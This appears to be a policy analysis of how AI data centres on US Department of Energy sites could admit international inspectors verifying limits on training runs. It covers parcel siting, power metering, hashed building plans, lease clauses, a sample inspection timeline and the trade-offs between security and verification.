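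On the department's land, the choice of parcel matters most. Savannah River has ten tracts on offer, but the site also includes the plutonium vault in K Area. World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River* notes that the department stores used fuel from research reactors in the site's L Area. If one of the tracts is close to a public highway, the NNSA could give that tract its own entrance and move the checkpoint behind it, so that inspectors would never enter the controlled part of the site.

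A mile of new two-lane road typically costs a few million dollars, and a plot near the boundary might also need longer power lines, but these costs are small for a gigawatt campus. A well-chosen plot would prevent most accidental exposure and weaken the case for excluding the data centre from inspection because of its location. Officials could still object because of neighbouring facilities, particularly if the NNSA later started weapons work next door.

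Separate power should be fairly easy to arrange. Under the Oak Ridge terms, a tenant needed written approval to connect to the department's electrical equipment and had to make its own arrangements with the utility. The city distributes electricity to the former K-25 parcel, so a meter on that supply would measure only the data centre's use. Savannah River and Paducah are to have new power plants, and engineers there would need to meter every line leaving each plant, including any that served the rest of the site. These meters would distinguish the data centre's power use from the rest of the site's, but inspectors would still not know what the chips were doing.

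If all outside network cables enter through one or two rooms, inspectors can monitor every outside connection from those rooms. The builders could also leave space and cable ducts for monitoring equipment that doesn't exist yet. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* aims for equipment that operators can add to existing data centres for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Brookfield's figures imply at least $70 billion of equipment at Paducah, so the targets there would be $7 billion and $700 million. Nobody has built the whole system, and the real cost could be higher. Spare ducts would cost far less than either figure and might save the operator from shutting down halls to install the monitoring equipment later.

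Building plans are useful to inspectors only if the inspectors can be sure nobody changed the plans later. The department already expected to see many of these plans at Oak Ridge, where a tenant had to submit drawings and specifications before the department would grant easements to the utilities. It also asked bidders to explain how they would control power at the rack, server and chip level.

A developer would not want to give a foreign government the same documents, but it could use what the Oxford Martin initiative calls cryptographic escrow. It would hand over a hash of the plans when construction began and show the plans when inspectors came. If it hashed each sheet separately, it could show inspectors the cooling and power drawings and withhold the alarm drawings. This costs almost nothing, and inspectors with reliable drawings have less reason to wander, which reduces accidental exposure.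 But a false plan would still match its own hash, so inspectors would have to compare the drawings with the building.

### In the lease

The Oak Ridge terms let "the Government and its agents and employees" enter the property for purposes that do not conflict with the tenant's permitted use. A foreign inspector is not a government employee and, on any natural reading, not its agent either. The department would need to add a term requiring the tenant to admit anyone the United States has agreed to admit under a present or future agreement on AI compute. The tenant would have to put the same condition in its contracts with customers. This could be awkward at Piketon, where OpenAI has already signed with SB Energy. The department would also have to make access to the private part of that campus a condition of leasing the federal part.

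A lease clause in which the tenant agrees to inspections would mainly save time, which matters because a large campus can finish a forbidden training run in hours. Congress could require inspections by law without such a clause, and a tenant at Oak Ridge would have to comply. But the owner of a private site can insist on a warrant before a chemical weapons inspection, and an AI law might well copy that procedure. A tenant that had already agreed to inspections in its lease would probably find it harder to insist on a warrant.

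The main difficulty with an inspection clause is negotiating it. A developer might want lower rent in exchange, and its lenders might worry about customers leaving. At Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy gave the most weight to the return to the government and the bidder's finances. The project plan, which included security, was among the factors given the least weight. An official who gave up rent to get an inspection clause would have been working against the department's scoring.

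The clause would also need an exemption from another part of the lease. Besides giving notice of visitors from a "foreign country of concern", a tenant at Oak Ridge might have to give notice of equipment that comes from such a country and would connect to the internet or another remote system, and of equipment whose source code was written there. A Chinese-made camera installed for an AI agreement would probably fit both descriptions, which could put the lease at risk.

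An entry clause prevents the tenant from refusing inspectors entry, but it does not bind the government. If officials decided that the national security exclusion applied, inspectors would still be unable to enter.

Classified work needs its own building and chips, and this could be the most expensive of the measures. Suppose a customer needs 50 megawatts for classified jobs, enough for about 33,000 H100s, and uses the chips 60% of the time. On a shared campus, the operator could sell the other 40% of the capacity to commercial customers, but in a separate building it would stand idle. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, that unused share is roughly $400 million of equipment. The operator would have a strong financial reason to mix classified and commercial jobs, so the lease would have to forbid it.

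Putting classified work in a separate building keeps the commercial halls open to inspection, but the classified hall would probably stay closed. The Oxford Martin initiative suggests that an agreement could begin by exempting a limited, small number of sites or workloads and tighten the limit over time. A separate building would make such a limit practical, because both sides could see how large the exempt part was. The exemption would still need to be small, since even one hall could hide a large training run.

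Neither the general lease requirements nor the possible mandatory clauses in the Oak Ridge invitation mention international inspection. Both cover foreign access only as a risk to manage. The other three invitations may differ, and a bill in Congress or an official statement may have raised the subject. Nobody has reported a signed federal lease for any of the three live projects, so there is no final text to compare with the invitation.

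### After the building opens

The department required each Oak Ridge bidder to propose a security plan covering physical, cyber and supply-chain risks. It expected to refine the plan with the winner and review it throughout the lease. Officials could add a chapter on managed access, setting out who meets the inspectors, which doors they use, what staff cover from view and who settles objections on the spot. Writing the chapter might take a few people several weeks, and it would need a review whenever the building or its neighbours changed.

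The chapter would also have to specify how long inspectors stay. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* envisages inspectors who work alongside data centre staff, question them about their work and examine the equipment by hand. A resident inspector would learn much more about the surroundings than one who visited four times a year. This would hardly matter at the K-25 parcel, but the host at Savannah River might prefer short visits and more cameras.

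A good plan prevents most accidental exposure, provided the other government has accepted it. Otherwise, its inspectors may see each covered door as an excuse to hide something. If the parcel of land is badly placed, screens along the road and a minibus with blinds would help at little cost. They would be less useful if inspectors had to watch the road to see what was being delivered.

Remote cameras reduce the number of visits, but a fixed camera near weapons work is itself a security problem. The system overview proposes some sensors that send only an alarm, for instance when servers give off suspicious radio signals or sound. A security officer could accept these more easily than a video feed. But an alarm alone gives inspectors very little information, and a government caught cheating could blame a faulty sensor. The overview therefore calls for both sides to agree beforehand on a series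 of increasingly detailed investigations that ends by attributing the alarm to a technical fault or to cheating.

Mock inspections would show whether any of this works. An American team would play the foreign inspectors, follow the planned route and write a report, which security officers would then search for secrets. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and adversarial testing of verification methods, and the first completed hall at Piketon or Paducah would be a convenient place to start. Each exercise would need perhaps a few dozen people for a week. The British trials under the Chemical Weapons Convention suggest that officials get better at giving access with practice. But they can also use the practice to learn how to give inspectors as little as possible, as American hosts tended to do in their briefings, so someone should judge the exercise by how much the inspectors could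 confirm.

No measure at an American site can stop China from closing its own military sites to inspectors. That depends on the terms of the agreement. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that other states could presume the refusal was hiding a more serious one. If that rule applied equally to Savannah River and to a Chinese base, both governments would have a reason to build their largest data centres on sites they were willing to open to inspectors.

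### One visit, from notice to report

The department has turned down data centres at Oak Ridge for now, but the former K-25 parcel is a useful place to imagine an inspection because much about it is public. Suppose a company runs a 100-megawatt commercial data centre with 67,000 H100s there, on the 67 acres around the historic footprint. Suppose also that an agreement requires countries to declare every training run above 10²⁵ operations and lets an international team visit with 24 hours' notice.

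| Time | What happens | Secret most at risk | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The inspectorate names the site and a team that the United States has already vetted | None yet, though the operator gains time to hide things | Cameras and hashed logs are already running |
| Hour 24 | The team drives in on a public highway | Almost nothing that a tourist could not see | None needed |
| Hour 25 | Inspectors hand in their phones and unpack two identical scanners | Anything a hidden transmitter could pick up | The host picks one scanner to take apart, and the team uses the other |
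| Hour 26 | The team compares the building's plans with their hashes | Alarm layout, weak points in the power supply | Alarm drawings stay closed |
| Hours 27–32 | Two pairs of inspectors scan 300 chips chosen at random | Customers' names, unannounced equipment | Staff cover everything except the serial numbers |
| Hour 33 | The team checks the month's chip-hours and meter readings | Customers' working patterns, training methods | The log gives totals for each type of job |
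| Hour 36 | Both sides sign a list of readings, and the team leaves | Traces of old enrichment work in dust | Overshoes stay behind, and staff wipe the equipment |
| Day 10 | The inspectorate sends its report to member governments | The site's exact capacity | The report follows an agreed format |

The 24-hour notice period is safe for a data centre of this size, because in that time it could do about 1.6 million chip-hours of work, less than a quarter of what a run at the threshold needs. At a 1-gigawatt campus, 24 hours would be far too long, so inspectors would have to rely much more on the cameras and meters.

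The chip count takes about five hours if each scan takes two minutes. A sample of 300 would very probably reveal whether 1% of the chips, or 670, were missing. Those chips would need 14 months to complete a run at the threshold, so occasional visits should catch the loss in time.

The accounts are harder to check. The data centre has about 48 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the log assigns 34 million to customers' requests, 10 million to a declared training run, and 4 million to idle time and repairs. If inspectors can confirm the first two entries, the remaining 4 million chip-hours are too few to complete a secret training run at that site in that month.

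To confirm the training run, however, the team would have to send samples to a mutually trusted data centre, and none exists. Until someone builds one, the team could vouch for the chips and the electricity in its report but would have to rely on the operator's account of much of the computing.

Dust is the only item in the table that comes from the site's nuclear past. Demolition of the K-25 building finished in 2013, and the department has been cleaning the soil, so the risk is probably small. But the United States planned to use its safeguards exclusion to prevent environmental sampling at former weapons sites, and visitors unintentionally collect samples on their shoes. An official could cite this as a reason to refuse the whole visit unless the managed-access plan already dealt with it, and providing disposable overshoes would be enough to do so.

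The neighbours might object too. Nuclear companies have been moving into the business park, and Kairos Power's Hermes test reactor is just across Poplar Creek. These companies could reasonably ask for screens around their own yards, but they chose a park that the public can already drive past.

### Security first, or access first?

The think tank CNAS holds that security should come first, and there is a good argument for this even if the goal is verification. Someone who steals a finished model gets the result of a large training run without doing one, and an agreement based on counting training runs would not reveal the theft. Any inspector or foreign device could also be used for spying. Baker and colleagues, who broadly favour verification, warn that without enough restraint it could compromise sensitive information and concentrate power.

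The opposite view is that federal land should make inspection easier. This view has no obvious advocate, but federal land provides many of the things verification researchers ask for. The campus's location is publicly known. Nuclear sites also have plenty of experience with guards and controlled entry, which the system overview assumes because seals and other tamper-evident devices cannot yet be trusted on their own against a capable government. The department can also impose conditions on a tenant and enforce them by ending the lease, which it could not do with a private landowner.

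The government whose compliance is in doubt also owns the land and controls the guards. The Oxford Martin initiative gives the example of two independent checks, which a cheat has a 20% and a 5% chance of evading, so the chance of evading both is only 1%. But if the checks are a camera at the loading bay and a seal on the hall, and the same American guards control access to both, a single order might defeat them together. The chance of evasion could then be closer to 5%. A guarded perimeter protects well against thieves, but a rival would want its own people or equipment at the gate to see what the host brought in.

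Many measures serve both security and verification. A log of everyone who enters the halls can expose either a thief or an operator who swaps chips. Limiting the site to a few network connections makes file theft and undeclared work easier to spot. The proposed cap on traffic between pods would also slow a thief trying to copy a model out of a pod.

The aims conflict more over people and equipment. Security officers want weeks to vet a visitor, while inspectors want to arrive before anyone can hide evidence. Vetting a pool of inspectors in advance, as the United States did for the plutonium vault at Savannah River, solves most of this timing problem. The system overview suggests that the host could require teams of mixed backgrounds, whose members would watch one another. Equipment is harder, because each government trusts only electronics it made itself, and the host's security staff will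 be especially wary of foreign devices.

The Oxford Martin initiative also suggests starting with inspectors from neutral third parties and delaying the release of their reports to the rival government, with shorter delays as trust grows. This would reassure a nervous host, but it would be a poor way to enforce a limit on training runs, because a rival that learned of a violation six months late could do little about it.

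The security objection seems manageable for a commercial data centre on a well-chosen parcel, because the secrets inside are the same ones any large AI company has to protect. The objection is much stronger for a building deep inside Savannah River. The best argument for federal land is that the Department of Energy can set conditions before construction starts. At Oak Ridge it used that power to ask about foreign ownership, fences and the visibility of a demolished building's outline. If the lease remains unsigned, the department could still ask Amentum for a separate entrance and an inspection clause.
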